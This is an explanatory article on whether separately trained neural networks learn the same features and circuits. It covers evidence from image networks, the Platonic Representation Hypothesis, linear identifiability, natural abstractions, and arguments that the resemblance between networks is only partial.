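# Do Different AI Models Learn the Same Representations? Universality beyond Early Vision

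## The universality hypothesis and its evidence from early vision

The universality hypothesis is the claim that separately trained neural networks form analogous features and circuits, meaning that they represent the same properties of their inputs and compute with them in the same ways. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does from its internal computations. Researchers in this field usually analyze one network at a time, and the work is slow, so it matters whether their findings also hold for other networks trained on the same task. The best-known evidence that they might comes from image networks, where researchers kept finding the same detectors of edges and curves. Researchers disagree about whether anything similar holds in language models, or for concepts more abstract than curves.

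### Basic terms

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. Each position in the list is a neuron, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. InceptionV1, an image classifier used in much of the early work, has neurons near its input whose activation rises when the image contains a curved line at a certain angle.

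Training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. Two networks with the same design and data but different seeds end up with different weights. Shuffling the neurons within a layer, together with their connections, doesn't change a network's output, so even if two networks learned identical detectors, the detectors would probably appear in different positions. Neuron 12 in one network might match neuron 87 in the other, so any comparison has to start by looking for neurons that correspond.

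A layer's activations for one input can also be treated as the coordinates of a point in the layer's activation space. This space has one dimension per neuron, so a layer with 4,096 neurons has a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction in it is a weighted mixture of neurons, such as 0.8 of neuron 5 plus 0.6 of neuron 12. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as such a direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, adds the causal condition that strengthening or weakening a feature should change the network's behaviour to match. One of its examples is a direction in a language model's activations that steers the model towards or away from refusing a request. Some features need more than one direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) cites language models that arrange the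 days of the week in a circle.

A circuit is a set of features or other components, and the weights connecting them, that together carry out one computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a circuit in InceptionV1 that ends in a car-detecting neuron. The neuron responds to wheel features in the lower part of its field of view and window features in the upper part.

In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature from one neuron over several that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and the term now covers any case in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Although a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, superposition is possible because the space has room for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. Later layers can still tell cars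 and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear together. Superposition makes individual neurons harder to interpret, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

Elhage and colleagues reproduced superposition in a toy network in 2022. The network, as Bereska and Gavves describe it, compresses a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h* = *Wx* and then estimates the original as *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by how much each feature matters. In Bereska and Gavves's illustration, five features have to fit into two dimensions, and the network represents more of them as each one becomes rarer in the data. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point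 out that neurons can acquire several meanings for other reasons, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool for separating such mixtures. It is a small separate network that takes a layer's activations *h* for one input and computes a much longer list *z*, in which almost every entry is zero. It then adds up the directions that belong to the few active entries to produce *ĥ*, a reconstruction of the original activations. In the standard version, training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the entries. Each entry, or latent, is meant to correspond to one feature. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used SAEs on the network's first five layers and found curve detectors at angles missing from the earlier list of curve neurons. One weakness that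 Barez and colleagues identify is that SAEs with different seeds can yield different features. Differences between the features found in two models may therefore come from the SAEs rather than the models.

### Curves and frequencies in image networks

*Zoom In*, an essay by a team then at OpenAI, made three claims about neural networks that its authors called speculative: features are the basic units of networks, weights join features into circuits, and "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". The third claim is the universality hypothesis.

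Researchers already accepted that image networks trained on natural photographs learn Gabor filters in their first layer. These are small striped patterns that respond to edges at a given angle. Olah and colleagues proposed that the similarity extends further, and showed two kinds of detector from slightly later layers in four networks of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). Curve detectors come in families, with each member responding to the same curve at a different angle. High-low frequency detectors respond where fine texture on one side meets smooth texture on the other, as when an object in focus stands before a blurred background. Nobody had expected high-low frequency detectors, so their recurrence is stronger evidence for universality than that of curve detectors. The team also found similar low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection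 of scenes, instead of the usual ImageNet photographs.

The team studied curve detectors thoroughly within InceptionV1. They generated images that maximised each neuron's activation, tested the neurons on synthetic curves and rotated photographs, and worked out from the weights how the neurons detected curves. They even set the weights of a replacement by hand and got similar behaviour. Their comparison across networks was far less thorough, and they called it "anecdotal". They wrote that a proper demonstration would characterise several features and show that the same features, not merely correlated ones, form in many models. For example, a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would be active on many of the same photographs but represent different features. For circuits, one would also have to find the same pattern of weights between matching features over several layers.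 The team thought the hypothesis was likely true, but did not know whether low-level vision was typical or an exception.

A follow-up article, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), came closer to that standard for one feature. It identified fifteen such neurons in a single layer of InceptionV1, then factorised the weights leading into them, which means breaking a large table of numbers into a few underlying patterns. This gave two components, one that responds to fine texture and one that responds to smooth texture, and each detector places them side by side at its own angle. The same analysis gave the same two components in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, including where there is no bottleneck like the one in InceptionV1, which might have produced the split by itself. The detectors also sat at similar depths in the networks that the article compared, between 29% and 33% of the way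 through.

That is good evidence that a feature and its connections from the previous layer can both recur. But it comes from only a handful of image classifiers, and only from the first third of their layers. For an AlexNet trained on scenes, the article identifies only "candidate" detectors at three orientations.

### An earlier and more mixed result

Five years before *Zoom In*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) had measured how similar the features of separately trained networks are in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four networks with the same architecture, adapted from AlexNet, on the same ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. All four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. The team recorded every neuron's activations over the validation images. For each neuron in one network, they then looked for the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activations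 had the highest correlation with its own.

Some neurons had near-perfect counterparts, but 17% of first-layer neurons had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, gave much the same pairs.

A neuron may have no partner because the other network lacks the feature, which would count against universality beyond the first layers, or because that network holds the same information in a different mixture of neurons. To distinguish these cases, Li and colleagues trained a map that predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. Predicting each neuron took an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in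 the second, with a modest loss of accuracy. They concluded that small groups of neurons span the same subspaces in different networks, while the individual neurons within a group vary. For example, one network might use six neurons to cover a range of face-like patterns, and another might use five.

From the third layer up, the maps predicted poorly even with no penalty, and the team did not know why. The 92% is therefore weak evidence that the fourth layers had learned different things. It is also based on counting neurons, which are often the wrong unit if features are directions. For example, SAEs later recovered curve detectors from InceptionV1 that a neuron-by-neuron comparison would have missed.

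### Strong and weak universality

Results of this kind support universality only in part, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) accordingly splits the hypothesis in two. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that models follow common principles but implement them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. For example, two image networks might both find the outlines of objects by assembling local pieces, one from curves and the other from corners and short lines. This would be consistent with the weak claim but refute the strong one. Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine elements of mathematical groups, and found that the networks shared an algorithm but used different components to carry it out.

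Some other authors define weak and strong universality differently, though Bereska and Gavves stay close to the definitions above. For Barez and colleagues, weak universality means that algorithms or patterns of computation recur, and strong universality means that internal representations approach one canonical form. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critical study of SAEs, uses "weak universality" for the view that features depend on task, data and architecture, and that models under the same constraints arrive at similar features. Chughtai and colleagues call nearly the same view strong. Two researchers can therefore both accept weak universality and expect different results when they compare two models.

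The finding of shared subspaces with different neurons supports strong universality if a feature is defined as a subspace, but counts against it if a feature is defined as a single direction. Reviewers have mostly favored the weak form. Bereska and Gavves judged in 2024 that the evidence supported weak universality but not strong. Two years later, Barez and colleagues also found strong universality less well supported, and noted that the case for it usually rests on similarity scores whose results recent studies have found fragile.

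### Three ways of going beyond early vision

Curves and textures are an easy case, and "beyond" them can mean three different things.

Deeper in the network, InceptionV1 has neurons for dog heads, built up over several layers from separate pathways for heads facing left and right. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that many researchers doubted whether neurons that seemed to detect ears, cars or faces really did so, let alone whether they also appeared in other models.

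The kind of data also differs. Language models process text, and nothing in text corresponds to an edge, but a feature of text can be as close to the raw input as an edge or a curve is. For example, researchers found neurons in language networks of the mid-2010s that tracked quotation marks and brackets.

Properties also differ in their level of abstraction, meaning their distance from the raw input. Edges and letters are close to the input, while truth, character traits and logical relations are far from it. Two language models may share a feature for open brackets without sharing one for honesty.

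The broadest positive answer is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on one statistical model of reality as they become more capable, regardless of their training data. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cautions that a representation may recur in every model and still make no sense to humans.

### What depends on the answer

Much of mechanistic interpretability studies small networks because people can reverse-engineer them completely. Chughtai and colleagues argue that if universality holds, what researchers learn from small models will carry over to the large ones in use. If it fails, researchers may still learn some general principles, but they should put their effort into automated methods that work directly on the models people care about. Olah and colleagues imagined that, in the best case, researchers could draw up a single "periodic table of visual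 features" that applies to every model. In the worst case, they wrote, researchers would have to pick a few models of particular importance to society and "hope they stop changing every year".

Whether models share features also affects how much work researchers must repeat for each new model. Researchers describe each latent of an SAE, but *What, Where, and How* (2026) notes that the dictionaries of two models have no built-in correspondence. Latent 4,000 in one has no particular connection with latent 4,000 in the other. A safety monitor that checks a model's activations for signs of deception presents the same difficulty, because it relies on directions in that model's activation space. If another model has the same feature, the developer may only need to find the map between the two spaces and check that the monitor still works, but if the two models share only principles, the developer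 has to build the monitor again.

Some research already depends on whether universality holds. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examines Anthropic's claims about SAE features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers had no access to that model's internals, so they used Llama 3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, and assumed enough universality to treat their results as indicative of Anthropic's. Their criticism applies to Claude only to the extent that this assumption holds.

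## The case that models converge on one representation

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The paper's "statistical model of reality" is the joint distribution over the events that generate the data, or roughly how likely different events are to occur together. A photograph and its caption record the same event, so an image model and a text model can both learn about the same distribution. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. Training data correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that models increasingly represent the reality that produces the data.

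Huh and colleagues treat a representation as a function *f* that turns each input into a list of numbers. They describe it by its kernel, *K*(*a*, *b*) = ⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩, where the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The kernel is in effect a table of how similar the model makes each pair of inputs, and two models are aligned to the extent that their tables agree. Rotating a model's activation space changes what every neuron responds to but not the table, so the hypothesis could be true of two networks with no matching neurons. The hypothesis also leaves out circuits, so it covers only part of the universality hypothesis.

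*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical paper, distinguishes two readings of the hypothesis. On the modest reading, models come to share a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. On the strong reading, they recover the structure of reality itself. It argues that the strong reading needs a criterion for what a representation is about, because some of the similarity between models may come from spurious correlations. Huh and colleagues' arguments concern the statistics of observations, so they support the modest reading better than the strong one.

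### Three pressures towards one solution

Training searches for a function that the architecture can compute and that has low error on the data, often with a penalty on complexity. Huh and colleagues find a pressure towards similar representations in each part of this process.

A model's tasks and data limit which representations will work. Only some representations are good enough for one task, and fewer are good enough for that task and several others. For example, a network that only has to tell dogs from cars could rely on fur, wheels or the road in the background, but a network that also has to judge distances and name materials has fewer shortcuts. Huh and colleagues regard language modelling as many tasks at once. Predicting the next word of a recipe takes different knowledge from predicting the next word of a physics textbook.

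Model size matters too. If one representation is best for a given objective, two small networks of different design may both be unable to compute it and may learn different approximations. Two large networks are more likely to be able to compute it, and so to learn the same representation.

But larger networks can also fit the same data in more ways, which on its own would make them less alike. Huh and colleagues reply that training favours simple fits. Some of this bias comes from deliberate measures such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. The bias also appears without such measures, and the researchers expect it to strengthen as models grow.

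These pressures reduce the number of solutions, but not necessarily to one. The argument from size holds only if there is a single best representation, or if different objectives have nearly the same one. If an image classifier and a language model had different best representations, making them larger would bring each closer to its own. Huh and colleagues give a reason to expect a shared best representation in a simplified world.

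### The idealised derivation

This world is a sequence of discrete events drawn from an unknown distribution. Each event produces exactly one observation of a given kind, such as an image or a sentence, and each observation could have come from only one event. A learner receives pairs of observations, some from events that happened close together in time and others from events picked independently. It has to tell the two kinds of pairs apart, and it scores each pair by the inner product of the two representations. This is contrastive learning, a common way to train image and sentence encoders.

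The best possible score is the log odds that the events happened close together. For observations *a* and *b*, this comes to

⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ = log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) ] + *c*

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability of drawing *a* and *b* as a nearby pair, *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) are their overall probabilities, and *c* is a constant. The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. For example, if *a* and *b* each make up 1% of observations, chance would put them together in 0.01% of pairs. If they make up 0.1% of nearby pairs instead, their PMI is log 10, or about 2.3.

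Now suppose one learner gets only images and another gets only sentences. Each event has exactly one image and one sentence, so two images occur together exactly as often as the two matching sentences do. Both learners therefore arrive at the same PMI values, up to a constant. The constants cancel when distances are calculated, so the learners agree on the distance between every pair of events.

Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often their pixels appear near one another in small photographs, and compared the result with the arrangement of twenty colour words in two language models. The arrangements were roughly the same and resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour differences.

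Outside the simplified world, most of the assumptions behind the derivation fail to some degree:

| Assumption | In practice |
|---|---|
| The world is a sequence of discrete events. | Many properties, such as position and brightness, vary continuously. |
| Each event has exactly one observation of each kind, and each observation has exactly one event. | This fails for nearly all images and text, because each leaves out things that the other records. |
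| Both learners meet the same events equally often and use the same time window. | This fails when people photograph different things from those they write about. |
| The learner compares pairs and scores them by an inner product. | This is true of some image and sentence encoders, but not of ordinary language models. |
| Some set of points has inner products that match the PMI table. | Huh and colleagues prove this for a sufficiently smooth world. They call the condition somewhat strict, but think that convergence doesn't need an exact match. |
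| Training reaches the best possible score. | With finite data, this holds at most approximately. |

The one-to-one condition is the most serious of these. An image can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a sentence can't convey everything about watching a total solar eclipse. Huh and colleagues accept that two models can't converge if their data contain fundamentally different information, and that abstract concepts will need a more nuanced version of the hypothesis. As a starting point, they suggest that two models can become only as similar as the information shared by their data and the capacity of each model allow. In a preliminary test, longer and more detailed captions did bring language models closer to vision models.

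The choice of learner also matters. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed a small theoretical model in which two learners have different contrastive objectives. With enough data, the learners agreed on which pairs were closer than others, but not on the distances themselves. Shi and colleagues also point out that the idealised learners agree on all distances, while the evidence Huh and colleagues collected from real models is about a much weaker property, the overlap between lists of nearest neighbours.

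Huh and colleagues name several other limits. They see less convergence in robotics, which has no standard way to represent the state of the world. There may be no reason for systems built for one narrow purpose, such as predicting protein structures, to resemble other systems. Models may also be alike because their builders often aim for human-like performance and prefer designs that suit the available hardware. Finally, the similarity between vision and language models reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remainder is noise or a real difference.

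### Why equal predictions lead to similar representations

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For models of this type there is a theorem that needs no idealised picture of the world. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered models that compute probabilities as

*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*′))

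In a language model, *x* is the text so far and *f*(*x*) is the list of *M* numbers that the network produces just before its output. Each possible next token *y* has its own stored list, *g*(*y*). The model scores each token by taking the inner product of *f*(*x*) and *g*(*y*), and the formula, called a softmax, turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and most image classifiers have this form.

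The theorem is that if two such models assign the same probabilities for every input, their representations are equal up to an invertible linear map, so *f*′(*x*) = *A f*(*x*) with the same matrix *A* for every *x*. Another matrix relates the lists *g* in the same way.

The proof is short. Take two possible next tokens, *y*₁ and *y*₂. The ratio of their probabilities is the same in both models, and the sum in the denominator cancels out of it. Taking logarithms leaves

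(*g*′(*y*₁) − *g*′(*y*₂))·*f*′(*x*) = (*g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₂))·*f*(*x*)

This is one linear equation connecting the two representations of *x*. *M* pairs of tokens give *M* equations. If the differences between token lists are linearly independent in both models, solving these equations gives *f*′(*x*) as a matrix times *f*(*x*). The matrix depends only on the tokens, so it is the same for every input.

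The independence condition requires at least *M* + 1 possible outputs. Language models have enough, since they choose among tens of thousands of tokens and *M* is 768 in the smallest version of GPT-2. The ResNet-50 image classifier has too few, because it normally has 1,000 classes and its *M* is 2,048. The theorem also requires both models to have the same *M* and exactly equal probabilities. Real training never produces exactly equal probabilities, and a later result shows that nearly equal ones don't guarantee similar representations.

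If the conditions hold, any feature that is a direction in one model's last layer has a matching direction in the other's. For example, if a direction in one model tracks whether a text is in French, the matrix gives a direction in the other that tracks exactly the same thing. However, an invertible linear map can stretch and skew a space as well as rotate it, so two inputs that are close together in one model may be far apart in the other. Linear identifiability therefore doesn't imply that the kernels agree, and the theorem alone doesn't establish the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

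Roeder and colleagues tested how closely real networks approach the ideal by finding the linear maps that make two models' representations correlate best, then averaging the correlations. For networks that learned to match patches of small photographs, this average rose with the amount of data and as the number of hidden units increased from 64 to 8,192. They also compared GPT-2 models of four sizes on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers were more strongly correlated than any of the three earlier layers they examined. This fits the theorem, although the theorem didn't strictly apply because the models had different widths and their predictions weren't equal. The theorem also gives no reason to expect similarity in the earlier layers, where researchers look for most features and circuits.

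### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis to explain why different learners would use the same concepts in their intermediate layers. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he states that most physical systems have a summary that is much smaller than the full system and contains the information relevant "far away" from it. He claims that these summaries are the high-level concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn roughly the same ones.

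The usual example is a box of gas. A full description lists the position and velocity of every molecule, but the gas's temperature, pressure and volume are typically enough to predict how it affects anything outside the box. A learner that needs such predictions would benefit from representing these three quantities, whatever its architecture. In the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth adds that something like this must be true fairly often for science to work as it does.

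In *The Telephone Theorem* he compares the world to the game in which people whisper a message down a line. A toaster is surrounded by successive layers of air, for example, and anything it does to the rest of the room has to pass through every layer. No layer can pass on more about the toaster than it received. Over a long enough distance, each piece of information either gets through every layer intact or disappears. *Natural Abstractions*, other researchers' detailed review of this work, supplied a formal proof. But the theorem doesn't limit how much gets through. It would hold even if every layer passed on every detail, so the claim that the summaries are small is still an empirical one.

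One can also identify the same information by its redundancy. Any part of a turning gear is enough to work out its overall rotation, but the vibration of one bit of metal is almost no help in predicting that of a distant bit. *Natural Latents* (2025), by Wentworth and David Lorell, turns this into a result about translation between agents. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two sets of observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable is a natural latent if *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given its value, and if one can work out its value from either set alone. The bias of a coin comes close to meeting both conditions for two long series of tosses. Once one knows the bias, the first series doesn't help predict the second, and either series is enough to estimate the bias accurately.

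If the first agent uses a natural latent and the second uses any other variable that makes *X*₁ and *X*₂ independent, the second variable must determine the first. Otherwise, even when the second variable is known, *X*₁ would still give information about the natural latent and therefore about *X*₂, which contradicts independence. So the second agent's variable contains everything in the natural latent, and may contain more. Wentworth and Lorell show that their conditions are necessary and sufficient for a guarantee of this kind.

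The guarantee applies only if learners use such variables. *Natural Latents* gives two reasons to expect that they often will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that connects the observations, which suits a system with limited room for passing information along. It is also the largest variable that the observations represent redundantly, which suits a system whose conclusions shouldn't depend on any single input. Both reasons plausibly apply to neural networks, since their layers have limited width and their data is noisy. But Wentworth and Lorell offer these reasons as intuitions and haven't shown that training produces natural latents.

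One commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* expected "tree" to be a natural abstraction because the concept depends mostly on trees, but thought that "justice" probably also depends on human instincts and their evolutionary history. Another argued that useful abstractions can exist even if there is more than one set of them, and took competing schools in science as evidence that there is. Wentworth agrees that needs affect which concepts a mind uses. For example, people on an island near the equator may never form a concept of snow. But he claims that natural abstractions are discrete, so two people who both have a concept can't have slightly different versions of it. He thinks this explains how people learn what a word means from so few examples. If he is right, two models could have different sets of concepts and still match exactly wherever the sets overlap.

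### A shared grammar beneath different languages

*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) predicts which layers of a network should be alike for a sentence and its translation, and by how much. The natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't make such predictions. The theory assumes that text has a hidden hierarchy whose upper levels are the same in every language, while the lower levels, such as vocabulary and simple syntax, differ.

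They built artificial languages on this principle. A sentence starts from one abstract symbol, and rules replace each symbol with two symbols on the level below. The main experiments use four levels of rules, so each sentence has 16 tokens. Each level has 16 symbols, and each symbol has four possible rules. Two languages share the rules for the upper levels but have their own rules and symbols further down. To make a translation pair, they generated the upper part of the tree once, then completed it separately in each language.

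For these languages, the best way to predict the next token is belief propagation. It first works upwards from the observed tokens to estimate the hidden symbols, then downwards from the highest level to the next token. Doshi and colleagues assumed that successive layers of a network carry out successive steps of this calculation, and worked out what the layers should contain.

The early layers should hold information about surface symbols, so translations should look unrelated there. The middle layers should hold the abstract symbols that both versions share, though the match should be imperfect because the prediction still depends on surface details. Similarity should then fall again as the network prepares to output a token in one language. This pattern differs from the one in image networks, where the first layers were the most alike, because two languages share no surface features for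 those layers to detect. It also differs from the GPT-2 result, in which all models read the same English text and had to predict the same next token.

Doshi and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on the artificial languages. The similarity between translations followed the predicted curve. It was higher when the languages shared more levels and when the networks had more training data, and lower when one language was rare in the data. In the theory, data has this effect because networks learn the lowest rules first and can't represent shared symbols until they have learned the rules up to the level where the languages meet. The experiment closest to testing universality used two networks with separate random starts, one trained on each language, and found a similar curve.

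The theory also distinguishes similar representations from aligned ones. Two languages have similar representations if the same sentences are neighbours in both. Their representations are aligned if the network also stores the shared information along the same directions, so that a simple classifier trained on one language works on the other without adjustment. In the experiments, the shared hierarchy was enough for similarity, but alignment also required sentences that mixed the two languages. The amount of data needed for alignment was roughly inversely proportional to the frequency of these mixed sentences. Without any, more data didn't produce alignment.

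Much of what a layer contains is carried over from the previous layer, including surface details that the network will need later. Subtracting the part that is linearly predictable from the previous layer should therefore leave the newly computed, more abstract information, and make the representations of a text and its translation more similar. Doshi and colleagues tested this new prediction on Mistral-7B, OLMo-3-7B and EuroLLM-9B, using European Parliament proceedings in English and in German, Romanian, Polish and Finnish. The subtraction generally increased similarity in the intermediate layers.

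That is good support for the account of how one model processes several languages, but weaker support for convergence between models, because the tests on real language models compared two languages within the same network. Only the artificial experiments compared separate networks. The theory also assumes a shared hierarchy, so it can't show that real data have one. Doshi and colleagues chose how quickly old information fades from the later layers in the theory to match the trained networks. Networks that saw no mixed sentences often learned a shortcut that moved the greatest similarity towards the end of the network. Doshi and colleagues suggest that images and captions, like two languages, could be surface forms of one hierarchy, but they haven't tested this.

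## The case that the likeness is partial or accidental

The arguments for convergence depend on conditions that real networks only partly meet, such as learning from the same events or making exactly the same predictions. Researchers who reject strong universality disagree about how much similarity remains when these conditions fail. Some think networks draw on a common family of solutions, while others think they share only broad categories. A more sceptical group points out that behaviour doesn't determine what happens inside a network, so any internal similarity between networks has to come from how they were trained.

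### A common family of solutions

The mildest of these views is weak universality, the claim that networks share principles but not particular circuits. In experiments with mathematical groups, Chughtai and colleagues could describe the whole family of circuits that networks learn, but networks differed from run to run in which of these circuits they learned and in what order. Every circuit in the family gives the right answer its highest score, so many different combinations solve the task.

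Chughtai and colleagues conclude that interpreting a single network is not enough to understand the others. A researcher who has taken apart one network has seen only one selection from the family. This is roughly like knowing that a loaf needs something to make it rise, but not whether a particular baker used yeast or baking soda.

They could describe the family because the mathematics of groups gives a complete list of its members. Nobody has such a list for tasks like recognising sarcasm or translating French. Without one, almost any partial similarity between two language models is compatible with weak universality, so the view predicts little about what a new model will contain.

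### Shared categories and different detail

A second view concerns models trained on different kinds of data. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that image and text models agree on the broad categories of things in the world but arrange the members of each category differently. They borrow the word *Umwelt* from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who used it for the world as a particular species perceives it. A tick senses differences in temperature and a bat senses echoes, so their worlds may overlap only a little. Koepke and colleagues think image and text models have overlapping *Umwelten* rather than increasingly accurate copies of one reality.

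One example from Koepke and colleagues is a photograph of a car. In a large enough collection, its nearest neighbour in an image model is another car in the same pose, while in a language model it is a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Both are sensible, but they don't match. In a small collection, both models might give the same picture because it shows the only other car. They report that agreement on close neighbours fell sharply when they enlarged the collection, and that neither stronger language models nor richer captions closed the gap.

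Gröger and colleagues proposed a related "Aristotelian" reading in 2026. After correcting similarity scores for chance, they found that models agreed little on the overall arrangement of inputs but still agreed on near neighbours. This reading and the *Umwelten* reading may describe the same thing, although they sound like opposites. Koepke and colleagues point out that comparing ten neighbours out of about a thousand images is still coarse, so agreement at that level may only reflect shared categories.

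The *Umwelten* reading mainly challenges the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which covers all kinds of data. It is a much weaker challenge to universality among models trained on the same kind of data, because Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between such models stayed high.

### Why behaviour leaves the inside open

The third view is that a network could have learned different features. Two networks can do exactly the same thing in different ways, so identical behaviour does not show that their features are identical. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and a network with two hidden neurons and one output is enough to demonstrate it.

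Suppose the two neurons in a layer have activations (3, 1) on input A and outgoing weights (2, 1). The output is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. Swapping the neurons along with their weights leaves the output at 7. Rotating the layer by 90 degrees changes the activations to (−1, 3). If the next layer undoes the rotation by using the weights (−1, 2), the output is still (−1) × (−1) + 2 × 3 = 7, although each neuron now responds differently.

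Swapping neurons or rotating the activations doesn't change the distances between inputs, but stretching does. Suppose two neurons have activations (3, 1) for input A, (3, 4) for B and (4, 1) for C. A is then at a distance of 1 from C and 3 from B. Multiplying the first neuron's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves all the outputs the same, but A is now at a distance of 10 from C and still 3 from B, so its nearest neighbour changes from C to B.

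Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed this freedom in two-layer linear networks, which compute *ŷ* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*. Replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix *Q*. To show how much freedom this and similar changes leave, they took a network that places items in a hierarchy and chose weights that arranged its hidden representations of the items in the shape of an elephant while keeping its answers correct.

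With a ReLU between the layers, the next layer can't undo most rotations, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. The next layer can still undo swapping neurons or multiplying a neuron's activation by a positive number. Braun and colleagues found in simulations that their main conclusions also held for nonlinear networks.

An elephant-shaped solution is possible but not necessarily likely. The solutions with the smallest total weight size all give the same table of similarities between inputs, which the training data determine. Networks that keep working when noise is added to their weights must also use representations that reflect the task, but networks that tolerate noisy inputs or perform well on new data need not. A training method that favours small weights, or weights that are robust to noise, might therefore explain why two networks have similar representations, while their shared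 behaviour alone does not.

Training can make an odd solution recur even when the task allows many others. *Learning the identity* (2026) studied simple networks that only had to reproduce their input. Each layer could have left the input unchanged, but stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error, often found layers that changed the input and then cancelled out each other's changes. SGD tended to produce characteristic structures of this kind from different random starts.

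### Nearly equal predictions and unlike representations

Linear identifiability, the theorem that equal predictions imply linearly related last layers, seems to limit this freedom. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked whether anything similar holds when predictions are only nearly equal. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one input *x* is

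KL = Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) log [ *p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*′(*y* | *x*) ]

where *p* and *p*′ are the two models' probabilities and the sum runs over all possible outputs *y*. They averaged this over inputs. The result is zero when the predictions are identical. Nielsen and colleagues proved that however small a positive value one demands, some pair of models achieves it even though no linear map brings their last layers close together.

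Their proof constructs such a pair. In the first model, every token's vector has the same length ρ, and each text's representation points most nearly towards the vector of the token that should come next. The second model exchanges the vectors among the tokens and moves each text's representation along with its most likely token, so groups of texts that were neighbours in the first model may now be far apart. As ρ increases, the texts' representations don't change, but both models put almost all their probability on the same token for each text. The models still rank the other tokens differently, but these tokens have such low probabilities that the difference adds almost nothing to the KL divergence.

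In a simulation, increasing ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two representations perfectly, never rose above 0.001.

The same thing may be possible in real models, because usually only a few next tokens are plausible and the rest have tiny probabilities. Ordinary training also does little to remove the disagreement, since minimising its loss amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the data distribution. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional last layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one run, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two networks had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their representations had a canonical correlation of only 0.55. The pair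 shows that networks can perform about equally well with different representations. It isn't an example of the extreme case in the proof, because the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, so their predictions weren't close in the theorem's sense.

A stricter measure of closeness restores the guarantee. Nielsen and colleagues' log-likelihood variance distance measures how much the difference between the two models' rescaled log-probabilities varies across inputs and outputs. Because it uses logarithms, a fall from one in a million to one in a billion matters as much as a fall from 0.1 to 0.0001. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the last layers, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2*M*ε, where *M* is the number of dimensions.

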